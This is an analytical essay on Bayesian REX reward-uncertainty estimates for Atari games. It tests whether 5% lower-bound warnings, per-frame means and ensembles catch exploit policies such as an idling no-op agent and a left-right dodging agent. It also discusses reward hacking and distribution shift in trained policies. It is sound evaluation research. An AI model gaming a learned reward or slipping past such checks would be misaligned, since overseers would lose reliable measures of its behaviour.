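This direct comparison takes no more computation than the original calculation. In the example, the unfamiliar policy beats the ordinary one by 59.5 on average, with a spread of 40.8, so it is better under about 93% of the samples, yet the lower-bound ranking places it below the ordinary policy. The idler (with the original spread of 0.2) is better than the ordinary policy under only about 66% of the samples. The direct comparison therefore distinguishes between these two policies, which the warning rule treats alike. It does not help with the missed exploit, which beats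 the ordinary policy under about 98% of the samples.

Subtracting a baseline also helps with comparison data, which may not determine the value of anything common to all the recordings. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) subtracts a reference vector in its lower confidence bound for linear rewards. If the reference resembles the policy in the features whose value is undetermined, the uncertainty about that value cancels.

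Others have used relative measures to set thresholds. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a robot can tell when it has seen enough demonstrations. They argue that a threshold in raw reward units is uninterpretable and propose two replacements:

- **Normalised regret** is the policy loss divided by the loss of a random policy. It is 0 for the best policy and 1 for a random one. Calculating it requires the best policy for every sampled reward function, which is impractical in Atari.
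- **Percentage improvement** is the policy's return minus the baseline's, divided by the baseline's. This is cheap, but it breaks down when the baseline's return is near zero or negative under some samples. The plain difference avoids the problem, though it has no natural unit.

In four simulated tasks, Trinh and colleagues required the lower bound on improvement to exceed 20%, 40% or 60%. The decisions had F1 scores between 0.95 and 1.00 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). At the higher thresholds, most errors came from underestimating good policies. This shows that relative thresholds can work in small tasks. However, the robot was given the right features, and the test did not include deliberate exploits.

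### Choosing the percentile

The 5% level is a convention. Brown and Niekum write that the right level depends on how catastrophic a failure could be and how averse to risk the user is, and that levels of 10% or below are common in practice. Trinh and colleagues call 5% the most common choice. The level matters a good deal in the worked example:

| Policy | 10% lower bound | 5% lower bound | 1% lower bound |
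|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| Idler | −156.3 | −229.0 | −365.3 |
| Good but unfamiliar | 27.0 | 11.8 | −16.7 |
| *If the spread of the idle weight is 0.04:* | | | |
| Ordinary | 15.8 | 14.4 | 11.6 |
| Idler | 48.7 | 34.2 | 6.9 |

At 10%, the false alarm disappears and the rule still catches the original idler. At 1%, the rule also catches the idler it missed before, but the good policy looks much worse. No level in the table gets every case right. Even at 1%, the newly caught idler would pass again if it idled for about 1,700 steps instead of 1,000.

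The choice of level therefore depends on whether it is worse to accept an exploit or to reject a good policy. Evaluators should choose the level before anyone looks at the scores, since someone who tries several levels can often find one that gives the verdict they want.

### Sampling error in the lower bound

A 5% lower bound depends on the samples near the bottom of the list, so it is usually less precise than the mean. The *effective sample size* of a random walk is the number of independent samples that would give the same precision. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) reports that this number is often lower for extreme percentiles than for the mean, and that this matters especially when a decision depends on whether a percentile is above or below a fixed value, as it does in the warning rule.

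They also provide a way to calculate the error. For an effective sample size of S, they take the 5th and 95th percentiles of a Beta(0.05 S + 1, 0.95 S + 1) distribution. These two fractions show how far up the sorted list to look for the ends of a 90% error interval.

By the rough calculation in the previous section, the Atari walk may have an effective sample size of only about 80 for an unfamiliar policy. The fractions would then be about 2.5% and 11%, and the error interval for the good but unfamiliar policy's bound would run from about −2 to 29. The ordinary policy's bound of 13.6 is well inside that interval, so the false alarm could appear in some runs of the sampler and not in others. The interval for the original idler's bound runs from about −293 to −146, so the rule would flag it every time.

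Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four random walks from different starting points and reaching an effective sample size above 400. That would narrow the unfamiliar policy's interval to between 5 and 19, which still includes 13.6, so close comparisons need more samples than this.

Bayesian REX uses the plain 5% value, without the safety correction that Brown and Niekum applied to losses and that Trinh and colleagues also use. For returns, the correction would move down the sorted list until there is 95% confidence that the chosen return is below the true 5% bound. With 80 independent samples, it would choose the lowest return on the list. With fewer than 59, even the lowest return does not give 95% confidence. A 1% bound requires at least 299 samples.

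### Noise from the rollouts

The feature counts are also estimates. Brown and colleagues averaged 100 rollouts per policy, up from 30 in the 2019 version. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so the increase cut the error by almost half. In Beam Rider, the true scores of one trained policy had a standard deviation of 2,121 around an average of about 5,500. If its returns under the learned reward vary similarly, the error is about 4% of the mean with 100 rollouts and 7% with 30. To check how this error affects the lower bound, one can repeatedly draw 100 rollouts at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the bound each time.

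Rare events are a greater problem. Suppose the ordinary policy in the example gets stuck in one rollout out of 100 and idles for 100,000 steps. Its true average is about 1,010 idle steps per rollout, which gives a mean of 121 and a lower bound of about −211. But 100 rollouts have a 37% chance of including no such run, in which case the policy looks ordinary. If they do include one, that single rollout determines both scores, so the longest rollouts are worth checking individually before interpreting the flag.

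## How well the scores ordered ordinary policies in Atari

A low bound can serve as a warning only if the scores are roughly right for ordinary policies. Brown and colleagues checked this in five games: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In each game they trained an agent on the game score and saved it at four stages, A to D, from worst to best. They saved it after 25, 325, 800 and 1,450 training updates, except in Enduro, where the agent scored nothing until much later and the stages ran from 3,125 to 4,875 updates. They ran each saved agent 100 times, calculated its mean and 5% lower bound without using the game score, and compared the results with that score.

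| Game | Policy | Mean | 5% lower bound | True score | Length (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| | B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| | C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| | D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Breakout | A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 203 |
| | B | 6.3 | 3.7 | 16 | 608 |
| | C | 10.6 | 5.8 | 28 | 849 |
| | D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 | 1,021 |
| Enduro | A | 324.7 | 48.2 | 7 | 3,322 |
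| | B | 328.9 | 52.0 | 26 | 3,322 |
| | C | 424.5 | 135.8 | 145 | 3,389 |
| | D | 526.2 | 192.9 | 200 | 3,888 |
| Seaquest | A | 24.3 | 10.8 | 339 | 1,078 |
| | B | 53.6 | 24.1 | 827 | 2,214 |
| | C | 56.0 | 25.4 | 872 | 2,249 |
| | D | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 | 2,265 |
| Space Invaders | A | 45.1 | 20.6 | 195 | 550 |
| | B | 108.9 | 48.7 | 436 | 726 |
| | C | 148.7 | 63.6 | 575 | 871 |
| | D | 150.5 | 63.8 | 598 | 848 |

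The scores ranked the policies correctly in four of the five games. In Seaquest, they put C just ahead of D, but the two policies' true scores differ by less than 2%, so this hardly counts as a mistake. The ranking also held somewhat beyond the range of the demonstrations, since D outscored the best demonstration in every game except Space Invaders.

This was a fairly easy test, however, because the tested policies behaved much like the demonstrations used to infer the reward functions. Both came from agents at various stages of training on the true score.

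### What the lower bound and the length add

The mean and the lower bound rank the policies in the same order in all five games, so the spread does not change the ranking of these policies. In Seaquest, the bound is 44% or 45% of the mean for all four policies, and in Space Invaders it is between 42% and 46%. Policies that behave alike produce the features in similar proportions, so their means and spreads increase together.

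In the 2019 version, the bound did slightly worse than the mean. Brown and Niekum tested the same games and stages. The four policies in each game form six pairs, for a total of 30 pairs across the five games. The mean ordered 27 of them correctly, while the bound ordered 25 correctly and tied on one. In Enduro, for example, the bound ranked C (−127.9) above D (−132.8), although D scored 216 points and C only 149. In the 2020 version, each measure ordered 29 of the 30 pairs correctly.

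Simply ranking the policies in the 2020 table by length, with longer runs counted as better, does almost as well. It gets 28 of the 30 pairs right, with one tie and one mistake. Brown and colleagues noticed this correlation between run length and performance, so they also tested policies that do nothing.

The learned rewards capture more than length. In every game, the predicted reward per frame (the mean divided by the number of frames) puts the policies in the same order as the mean, but how much it contributes to the differences between means varies. In Beam Rider, D's mean is 3.4 times A's because D's runs are 2.2 times as long and have 1.6 times the predicted reward per frame. In Seaquest, D's mean is 2.3 times A's, but nearly all of the difference comes from length, as D's predicted reward per frame is only 9% higher. The only two policies with runs of equal length, A and B in Enduro,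 are in the right order, but B's mean is only about 1% higher even though B scored more than three times as many points.

The correlation comes partly from the games themselves. Brown trained agents whose only reward was +1 for every time step. These agents averaged 5,584 points in Beam Rider, 69 in Breakout and 624 in Space Invaders, beating policy D in all three games. In Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can prolong the game by doing nothing, they scored 0 and 1. A reward function that mostly rewards survival can therefore pass a ranking test in the first three games without capturing what the player is supposed to do.

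### Human players

Brown and colleagues also scored recordings of one of them playing well, badly or deceptively. Each of these scores comes from a single recording, so it describes one run rather than a policy's average.

In Beam Rider, all four recordings lasted 1,000 steps, so length could not help:

| Beam Rider player | Mean | 5% lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: plays well | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1,092 |
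| Bad: tries to play but does poorly | 10.7 | 4.5 | 396 |
| Adversarial: moves and shoots but avoids hitting enemies | 8.4 | 2.4 | 176 |
| Pessimal: never shoots and steers into enemy bullets | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

Both measures rank the four policies correctly. A reward function that rewarded moving and firing would have placed the adversarial player near the top. Brown and colleagues take the correct ranking as evidence that the learned reward function rewards destroying enemies and avoiding their fire.

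The differences in mean predicted return are small compared with the differences in score. The good player scored 2.8 times as much as the bad one, but its mean is only 16% higher. The pessimal player scored nothing, yet its mean is more than half the good player's. So any player can get much of the predicted return in this game by staying in it for 1,000 steps.

The Enduro recordings were also equally long, at 3,325 frames:

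| Enduro player | Mean | 5% lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: tries to play well | 246.7 | −113.2 | 177 |
| Periodic: passes cars, then slows down and lets them pass | 230.0 | −130.4 | 44 |
| Neutral: stays beside the last car | 190.8 | −160.6 | 0 |
| Ram: drives fast into other cars | 148.4 | −214.3 | 0 |

The order is right again, and it even separates the two players who scored nothing in a sensible way.

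The ordering is worse when the human players are compared with the saved agents. The good human player scored 177 points in Enduro, and policy A scored 7 in almost the same number of frames, but the human's mean is lower, at 246.7 against 324.7. The lower bounds are negative for all four human players and positive for all four saved agents. If Brown and colleagues used the same reward samples in both tests, their method would rank a competent human below an agent that had barely learned to play.

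People and trained agents may produce different features even when they play equally well, for instance because they steer differently. The demonstrations came only from agents, so they contain little evidence about which of these differences matter. The scores correctly ranked recordings by one person, but this does not show that they can compare players with different styles.

### Longer games in Space Invaders

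In Space Invaders, the eight recordings had different lengths, and here the ranking went wrong. Brown and colleagues then scored only the first 600 steps of each recording. (The caption of their table gives 6,000, but the text and the listed lengths give 600.)

| Space Invaders player | True score | Length | Mean, whole recording | Bound, whole recording | Mean, first 600 steps | Bound, first 600 steps |
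|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: plays as well as possible | 515 | 1,225 | 198.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 22.8 |
| Every other: shoots only two columns of aliens | 315 | 728 | 56.2 | 25.9 | 34.6 | 15.0 |
| Hold and fire: shoots rapidly without dodging | 210 | 638 | 44.3 | 18.6 | 40.9 | 17.1 |
| Shoot shelters: destroys its own shelters | 80 | 712 | 47.0 | 20.6 | 33.0 | 13.3 |
| Hide: stays behind a barrier and never shoots | 0 | 938 | 83.0 | 39.0 | 32.4 | 13.8 |
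| Miss: dodges and shoots but avoids hitting aliens | 0 | 867 | 66.0 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 11.3 |
| Flee: keeps moving and never shoots | 0 | 722 | 45.1 | 19.8 | 31.3 | 11.9 |
| Pessimal: steers into enemy fire and never shoots | 0 | 266 | 0.5 | −13.2 | – | – |

On the whole recordings, the mean ranks "hide" and "miss" second and third, ahead of three players who hit aliens. Its order matches the order of recording length except for "flee" and "shoot shelters", whose lengths differ by ten frames. It misorders eight of the 22 pairs with different true scores. The lower bound gives the same order as the mean, so it does not flag players who survive without scoring. "Hide" has a higher lower bound than policy A, 39.0 against 20.6, although A averaged 195 points.

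Cutting the recordings to 600 steps fixes most of this. The three highest scorers now rank in the top three, and the mean gets only one of 18 pairs wrong, placing "hold and fire" above "every other". The bound also places "hide" slightly above "shoot shelters". These counts use scores from the whole recordings because Brown and colleagues don't list separate scores for the first 600 steps. The comparison excludes the pessimal player because it had already lost.

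The two sets of results also show that length affects the predicted reward through more than a fixed bonus per frame. The mean predicted reward for "Hide" is 32.4 over the first 600 steps, or 0.054 per step. The remaining 338 steps add 50.6, or 0.150 per step. The predicted reward per step nearly tripled even though the player was still hiding and hitting nothing. For "Miss", it rose similarly, from 0.050 to 0.135.

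Late frames may look valuable because only the better demonstrators survived long enough to reach similar frames. Subtracting a constant from every frame's reward would not remove this effect, whatever its cause.

### Policies trained on the learned reward

The tests so far used agents trained on the true score and people who played in a chosen style. In practice, the policy being judged has usually been trained on the learned reward.

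Brown and colleagues report mixed results for ordinary policies. In Enduro, two such policies scored 497 and 134 points. The means and bounds both correctly placed the first above D and the second between B and C. In Space Invaders, two ordinary policies scored 1,144 and 928, and both measures correctly ranked them first and second, ahead of D.

In the Enduro table, the score of 497 belongs to the policy trained on the mean reward, but in the accompanying text it belongs to the MAP policy. The paper's "mean" and "MAP" labels also conflict in the ablation.

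In Beam Rider, the ranking failed. Brown and colleagues took the first 2,000 steps of play from a policy trained on the true score and from one trained on a reward function from Bayesian REX:

| Beam Rider policy | Mean | 5% lower bound | True score in 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649 |

The policy trained on the learned reward has almost twice the mean and twice the bound, but it scored less than a third as many points. Even its lower bound is above the other policy's mean. Length cannot explain this, because both recordings are equally long. The warning rule would not help either, since the mean and the bound are both high. (A third policy in this test, an exploit that moved rapidly left and right, correctly came last.)

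The misranked policy was not a bad player, since policies trained on the learned reward averaged between 5,500 and 5,900 points over whole games of Beam Rider. They seem to score slowly but survive for a long time, which fits how well Brown's survival-only agent did in this game. Brown and colleagues don't report whole-game scores for the policy trained on the true score, so that policy's lead in the first 2,000 steps may not last. But the mean and the bound covered the same 2,000 steps as the true score, and they still ranked the wrong policy first by a wide margin.

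The 2019 version contains more cases of this kind. Brown and Niekum trained two policies on learned rewards in each of the five games and evaluated them over whole games. The mean ranked all ten above D, but two in Beam Rider and one in Seaquest scored lower than D. One of the Beam Rider policies had a mean of 97.4 and a bound of 61.2, compared with 20.7 and 9.6 for D, but it scored 879 points to D's 2,619.

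The lower bound ranked only five of the ten correctly. It ranked the same three policies too high and put both Enduro policies below D, although each had more than twice D's score. The 2020 version improved the features and had much better Enduro results, but the Beam Rider failure remained.

### Why optimised policies are a harder test

Training on a learned reward selects for the reward's errors as well as for good play. Suppose each candidate policy's learned return is its true return plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. A policy whose learned return is 10 above average will then, on average, have a true return only 5 above average, and the other 5 is error. If the policy is instead selected for its true return, the expected error is zero. The saved agents A to D were selected for true return, so testing them could not show how far training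 on the learned reward would exploit its errors.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this difference into its definition of reward hacking. It starts with a *proxy* reward, such as a learned one, that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks this correlation. The tests on saved agents show that the learned reward correlated with the true reward before anyone optimised it, but under this definition every case of reward hacking starts with such a correlation.

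*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in language models as distribution shift. The optimised policy produces responses that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data, so accurate predictions on that data do not guarantee good behaviour.

Ranking saved agents correctly is therefore a minimum requirement for a set of reward samples. A better test would compare policies trained on the learned reward with policies of verified quality, over the same number of frames. The Beam Rider comparison did this with two policies, and the scores ranked them in the wrong order.

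## Whether the lower bound exposed exploit policies in Atari

The mean and the lower bound ranked the saved agents in the same order, so those tests provide little evidence about the warning rule. The rule matters when a bad policy gets a high mean. To create such a case, Brown and colleagues used a *no-op policy*, which chooses "do nothing" at every step. It never scores a point, but in some games it survives very long, and most learned rewards for Atari games favour longer play.

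They ran this policy in all five games, and its true score was 0 each time. The emulator stopped any run that reached 99,994 steps.

| Game | Mean, no-op | Mean, A to D | 5% lower bound, no-op | 5% lower bound, A to D | Length of no-op run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 102.5 | 17.1 to 57.6 | −1,557.1 | 7.9 to 31.5 | 99,994 |
| Breakout | 41.2 | 1.5 to 13.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 6.2 | 7,000 |
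| Seaquest | 2,471.6 | 24.3 to 56.0 | 842.5 | 10.8 to 25.4 | 99,994 |
| Enduro | 245.9 | 324.7 to 526.2 | −31.7 | 48.2 to 192.9 | 3,322 |
| Space Invaders | 18.8 | 45.1 to 150.5 | 3.8 | 20.6 to 63.8 | 504 |

### Three real tests

In Beam Rider, the lower bound exposed the no-op policy. After the player's ship has been hit, the game sends no new enemies until the player moves, so an idle player can last until the emulator stops. The no-op policy's mean is almost twice that of D, the best saved agent, so ranking by the mean would have favored it. But its lower bound is −1,557.1, while even the worst agent, A, has a bound of 7.9. If the random walk provided only about 80 independent samples, as the earlier rough calculation suggests, the error interval for the no-op policy's bound would run from about −1,880 to −1,140, so sampling error can't explain the gap.

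In Breakout, the player has to press a button to release the ball, and the no-op policy never does. The policy's mean is three times D's. Its lower bound is 1.0, which is below those of B, C and D but above the 0.5 of A, an agent that averaged about two points. An evaluator would therefore become suspicious only if B, C or D were available for comparison. Sampling error matters here: with 80 independent samples, the interval for the no-op policy's lower bound would run from about −7 to 11, which includes the bounds of all four agents.

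In Seaquest, the lower bound failed to expose the no-op policy. That policy's mean is 44 times D's and its lower bound is 33 times D's, so both measures rank a policy that scores nothing far ahead of every agent that plays. A stricter level would hardly have helped. If the sampled returns are roughly normally distributed, the no-op policy's 1% lower bound is still about 170, compared with about 13 for D, and the average of its worst 5% of returns (CVaR) is about 430. The no-op policy falls behind D only at levels below about 0.65%. Brown and colleagues corrected the ranking by adding a ranked recording of the no-op policy and sampling again, which required knowing about the exploit beforehand.

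The other two games don't test the warning, because the mean already ranks the no-op policy last, as does the lower bound. In Enduro, the car crawls along the track and loses the race. Brown writes that doing nothing can make a game of Enduro arbitrarily long, but this run ended after 3,322 frames, no later than those of A and B. In Space Invaders, alien fire ends the game after about 500 frames. The human player who hid behind a barrier in Space Invaders was a better test, and the lower bound gave no warning there.

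The paper's captions for Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders make the lower bound look more useful than it was. They describe the no-op policy as having a high mean and a low lower bound, but this doesn't match the numbers in any of the three games. In Seaquest both values are very high, and in the other two games both are the lowest of the five policies.

By this reading of the tables, the lower bound clearly exposed the exploit in one of three real tests, partly exposed it in another and missed it in the third. Three tests are too few to estimate how often the warning works, especially since they all used the same exploit.

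### Reward per frame

Dividing each mean by the length of the run shows how much predicted reward a policy collects per frame:

| Game | A | B | C | D | No-op |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 0.0125 | 0.0161 | 0.0190 | 0.0194 | 0.0010 |
| Breakout | 0.0074 | 0.0104 | 0.0125 | 0.0136 | 0.0059 |
| Seaquest | 0.0225 | 0.0242 | 0.0249 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 |
| Enduro | 0.0977 | 0.0990 | 0.1253 | 0.1353 | 0.0740 |
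| Space Invaders | 0.0820 | 0.1501 | 0.1708 | 0.1774 | 0.0373 |

In Seaquest, the no-op policy earns about 0.025 learned reward per frame, the same as D, although D averages 888 points and the no-op policy scores none. The learned return over a whole run therefore depends almost entirely on how long the agent survives, so an agent that survives 44 times as long gets 44 times the return.

The learned reward can't depend only on how long a game lasts, however. The two policies that Brown and colleagues trained on learned rewards in Seaquest scored hundreds of points in games of about 2,200 frames, while Brown's survival-only agents scored almost nothing. The learned reward presumably varies enough from moment to moment to make playing worthwhile, and these variations average out over a game.

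Discounting may also have kept training away from the exploit. With a common discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value, so surviving for 100,000 steps is worth hardly more than surviving for 2,000. But the evaluation adds up all rewards at full value, so a policy can score very well even though training on the same reward would be unlikely to produce it. Training with less discounting might find the exploit.

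In Beam Rider, idling earns about 0.001 per frame, about a nineteenth of what D earns. Under the normal approximation, about 46% of the sampled reward functions give idling a negative return. Because the run lasts almost 100,000 frames, small per-frame differences between the reward functions add up to very large differences in total return.

The lower bound exposed the no-op policy in Beam Rider mainly because the average reward for idling happened to be close to zero. Uncertainty about idling was also somewhat higher there than in Seaquest, but this explains only part of the difference between the games. The no-op policy's spread per frame is 1.9 times D's in Beam Rider and 1.2 times D's in Seaquest. If idling in Beam Rider had earned as much per frame as D's play, with the same spread as before, the no-op policy's lower bound would have been about 280, nine times D's, and the rule would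 have missed the exploit there too.

Beam Rider may not have needed a lower bound. The mean reward per frame ranks the no-op policy last there, and also in Breakout, Enduro and Space Invaders. It fails only in Seaquest, where it ranks the policy second. The lower bound for whole runs ranks the policy last in three games, second to last in Breakout and first in Seaquest. On these five runs, dividing the mean by the length works slightly better than calculating the spread.

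Doing both works better still. In all five games, the lower bound per frame ranks the no-op policy last. If every policy in Seaquest had run for 2,000 frames and earned reward at its average rate, the no-op policy's mean would have been 49.4, within the other policies' range of 45.1 to 49.8. Its lower bound would have been 16.9, below their range of 20.0 to 22.6. This is a weak version of the pattern the warning rule is meant to detect.

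Scaling down the score of a long run only approximates the score of its first 2,000 frames. An early part of a run can look quite different from the whole, as with the hiding player in Space Invaders, so scoring the actual frames is safer.

### How the length of the run decided Breakout

The no-op run in Breakout lasted 7,000 frames, compared with 99,994 in Beam Rider and Seaquest. Brown and colleagues don't explain the difference. The lower bound is positive, so a longer run would have raised it.

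Hardly anything on the screen changes until the ball is in play, so each additional frame should add about the same reward. After about 43,000 frames, the no-op policy's lower bound would overtake D's 6.2. After 99,994 frames, its mean would be about 590 and its lower bound about 14. It would then rank first among the five policies on both measures, so the lower bound would have missed a second exploit policy instead of partly catching it.

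The choice of percentile matters just as much. Under the normal approximation, the 10% lower bound for the original 7,000 frames is about 9.9 for the no-op policy and 7.9 for D, so the no-op policy would rank first at a commonly used level. Brown and colleagues also selected policies at risk tolerances from 0 to 1, and report that accepting more risk in Breakout led to policies with a higher expected return. If the candidates had been the no-op policy and the four saved agents, accepting slightly more risk would have selected the no-op policy, the only one that never scores.

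The 2019 version, which used other features, seems at first to give a clearer result. Brown and Niekum tested the no-op policy only in Breakout, and there they let it run for all 99,994 steps:

| Policy, 2019 version | Mean | 5% lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −1.7 | 2.2 |
| D | 21.5 | 11.6 | 43.8 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 2,030.4 | 75.7 | 419.7 |
| No-op | 6,256.2 | −134.9 | 0 |

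The no-op policy has by far the highest mean and the lowest bound, which is the pattern that should trigger a warning. The learned reward was also worse in the 2019 version than in the 2020 version. Idling earned about three times as much per frame as D's play in 2019, so the mean per frame would not have exposed the exploit. In 2020, idling earned less than half as much as D's play. The 2019 result is the best example of the spread providing information that length alone does not.

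But the lower bound only narrowly exposed the no-op policy. Although the policy's bound of −134.9 is far below A's −1.7, it is below zero by less than a twentieth of the spread of the policy's return, which is about 3,900. If the spread had been 5% smaller, the bound would have been about 185, more than twice that of any other policy in the test. For very long runs, the lower bound is a small difference between two large numbers, the mean and 1.645 times the spread, so a minor change to the features or the samples can turn a strong warning into a strong recommendation.

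### Mean divided by spread

For a policy that behaves uniformly, the ratio of mean to spread doesn't depend on how long the run lasts. The papers don't report this ratio, but the normal approximation gives an estimate from the published figures:

mean / spread ≈ 1.645 × mean / (mean − 5% lower bound)

For the no-op policy in Breakout, this is 1.645 × 41.2 / (41.2 − 1.0) ≈ 1.7.

| Game | A to D | No-op |
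|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3.1 to 3.6 | 0.10 |
| Breakout | 2.5 to 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Seaquest | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Enduro | 1.9 to 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Space Invaders | 2.9 to 3.0 | 2.1 |

The no-op policy has the lowest ratio in every game, even in Seaquest, where the four saved agents are all very close to 3.0 and the no-op policy is at 2.5. So the Seaquest samples contained some sign that idling was unusual, but the lower bound did not show it because the run was so long.

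This calculation was made after the fact on five games, and no single cut-off works for all of them, so there is good reason not to turn it into a rule. A cut-off of 2.6 would catch all five no-op runs but would also flag A in Breakout and all four agents in Enduro. A cut-off of 1.8 would flag none of the saved agents but would miss the exploits in Seaquest and Space Invaders. Comparing each policy only with others in the same game avoids this problem but requires several trustworthy policies per game.

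The ratio can put policies in the wrong order even within one game. In the 2019 Breakout test, it was about 1.6 for the no-op policy and only 0.5 for A, which did play the game. A policy that earns almost nothing has a low ratio because its mean is close to zero.

A more serious problem is that strong policies can also have low ratios. In the 2020 version, the MAP policy in Breakout averaged 401 points, about ten times D's score, but its ratio was about 0.3, far below the no-op policy's 1.7. In Space Invaders, the two policies trained on learned rewards scored far more points than all four saved agents, but their ratios of about 2.8 were slightly lower than the agents' ratios. A low ratio means that a policy's estimated return varies widely across the samples relative to its average, which can happen with good play as well as bad.

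### An exploit that came from training

Besides the no-op policy, which nobody had trained to exploit anything, Brown and colleagues tested an exploit that reinforcement learning had found. An earlier version of Bayesian REX that did not use all of the label-free training tasks had produced a Beam Rider policy that pressed left and right repeatedly. This kept the ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes, where it could survive for a very long time.

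The 2,000-step Beam Rider comparison included the left-right policy and two ordinary policies, one trained on the true score and one on the learned reward. The left-right policy scored 2.2 points, while its predicted return under the inferred rewards had a mean of 28.8 and a lower bound of 10.2.

The exploit ranked last on both the mean and the lower bound, so the mean was enough to reject it without the lower bound. The left-right policy did have the widest spread relative to its mean, as expected of an exploit. Its lower bound was only 35% of its mean, compared with 53% and 56% for the other two policies.

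However, cutting the recordings to 2,000 steps removed the exploit's main advantage, which is that it survives for a long time. The left-right policy had a mean of about 0.0144 and a lower bound of about 0.0051 per frame. If it continued at that rate, and if the same reward samples produced both sets of results, it would overtake D's whole-game mean after about 4,000 frames and D's lower bound after about 6,200. Over 10,000 frames, its mean would be 144 and its lower bound 51, compared with 57.6 and 31.5 for D. An evaluation of whole games would then have missed this exploit, even though the lower bound exposed the no-op policy in the same game.

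The test was also easier than it looks, because the policy had learned to exploit an older reward function but was evaluated with newer samples. Its exploits would not necessarily work on the new features. A policy trained on a reward function from the same posterior used to detect exploitation may exploit errors that many of the samples share.

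## Replacing full sampling with ensembles or dropout

Bayesian REX can sample thousands of reward functions quickly because it freezes the features and varies only one layer of weights. Ensembles and dropout are common substitutes that don't need this restriction.

An *ensemble* consists of several reward networks that researchers train separately. Each starts from different random weights and often sees a different subset of the data, so the networks should agree where the data settle the answer and may disagree elsewhere. (Ensembles are also the predominant way to estimate uncertainty in reward models for language, according to *RewardUQ* (2026).)

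*Dropout* switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that it can also approximate Bayesian inference. If dropout stays on after training, each random pattern of switched-off weights, called a mask, gives a different prediction, and the variation between predictions is the uncertainty estimate. This requires training only one network, which *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes as an advantage for surgical robots.

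Brown and colleagues tried both ensembles and dropout in the five Atari games. Their ensemble had five T-REX networks, trained with different seeds on different short clips from the same 12 demonstrations. For dropout, they trained one network on whole demonstrations and switched off each last-layer weight with probability 0.5. They used the same mask for every frame of both recordings in a pair, so each mask acts as a single reward function. To score a policy, they ran 100 rollouts through each of the five ensemble networks, or through the dropout network with each of 50 masks.

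### The ensemble in Atari

The table shows the ensemble's scores for the saved agents A to D, from worst to best, and for the no-op policy. All scores are relative to A, because Brown and colleagues subtracted each network's average return for A from that network's other predictions.

| Game | Mean, A to D | Mean, no-op | Bound, A | Bound, B | Bound, C | Bound, D | Bound, no-op |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
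| Beam Rider | 0 to 282.0 | −1,000.0 | −119.5 | −63.7 | −173.8 | −304.0 | −5,643.7 |
| Breakout | −305.8 to 0 | −39,338.4 | −506.3 | −1,509.1 | −1,780.7 | −2,140.0 | −95,987.2 |
| Seaquest | −425.2 to 0 | −19,817.9 | −320.9 | −889.3 | −784.3 | −837.3 | −28,209.7 |
| Enduro | 0 to 1,081.1 | −1,618.1 | −137.7 | −157.4 | 232.2 | 270.3 | −3,875.9 |
| Space Invaders | 0 to 446.5 | −211.9 | −136.8 | −47.9 | −6.0 | 9.0 | −311.9 |

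The no-op policy's bound is lower than those of all four saved agents in every game, including Seaquest, where Bayesian REX ranked it first. But its mean is also the lowest in every game, so ranking by the mean would have been enough, and there was no exploit for the ensemble's disagreement to expose.

On ordinary policies, the ensemble's bounds put only 14 of the 30 pairs of saved agents in the right order, compared with 29 for Bayesian REX. The ensemble's means did better, with 22 correct. In Breakout, its bounds reversed the true order completely.

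In Seaquest, the same error may explain why the ensemble caught the no-op policy and why it ranked D below A. D scores far more points than A, but its games last about 1,190 frames longer and the ensemble gives it a return 386 lower. If the networks penalise extra time, they will rank a policy that idles for 100,000 frames last, but they will also rank good players below bad ones. An agent that Brown and colleagues trained on the ensemble's reward in Seaquest scored 0 in every rollout. Catching the no-op policy in this game is therefore weak evidence that the ensemble had learned what the game rewards.

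In Space Invaders, too, the ensemble gave strong policies low bounds. The two policies trained on Bayesian REX rewards had high means but the two lowest bounds of the seven policies, −392.4 and −387.2. The no-op policy had the third lowest, −311.9. An evaluator who followed the warning rule would have flagged the two best players, which Bayesian REX ranked first and second.

### Why five networks are too few for a 5% bound

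A 5% lower bound depends on the least favourable 5% of the plausible reward functions, and five networks usually include none of these. If the networks were independent samples from the posterior, all five would give returns above the true bound with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%. An ensemble would need 14 networks for a better than even chance of including one below the bound, and 59 for a 95% chance.

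Brown and colleagues could still calculate a 5% bound because they pooled the rollouts, which gave 500 returns per policy, 100 from each of the five networks. The bound is then about the 25th lowest return. If one network predicts much lower returns than the other four, its 100 returns are the lowest in the pool, and the bound is that network's 25th percentile. It then describes a mildly unlucky game under one reward function rather than an average game under an unfavourable one. Bayesian REX avoids this by averaging over rollouts before taking the percentile.

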